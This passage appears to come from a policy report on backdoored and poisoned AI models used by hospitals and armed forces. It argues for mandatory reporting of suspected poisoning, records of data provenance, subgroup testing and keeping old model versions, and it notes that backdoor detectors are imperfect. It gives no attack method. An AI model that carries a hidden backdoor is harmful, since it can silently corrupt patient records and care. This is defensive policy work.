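| NSA guidance and NIST taxonomy | No | Yes | No | No |

Reporting is the easiest gap to close. If a hospital finds a backdoor in a commercial model before anyone is harmed, and no patient records have been altered, it may have no legal duty to warn other hospitals that use the model. Section 524B requires manufacturers of cyber devices to have a plan for disclosing vulnerabilities, but the plan helps only if the manufacturer learns of the backdoor. Regulators could require hospitals and suppliers to report suspected poisoning, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

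Regulators could require measures that organisations already know how to take, such as testing a model separately on small groups of patients, recording where its data came from and keeping its old versions. Armed forces could put the same requirements in their contracts, including contracts for models they adopt within 30 days. A compulsory test for backdoors would be harder to write, because existing detectors miss some backdoors and flag some clean models.
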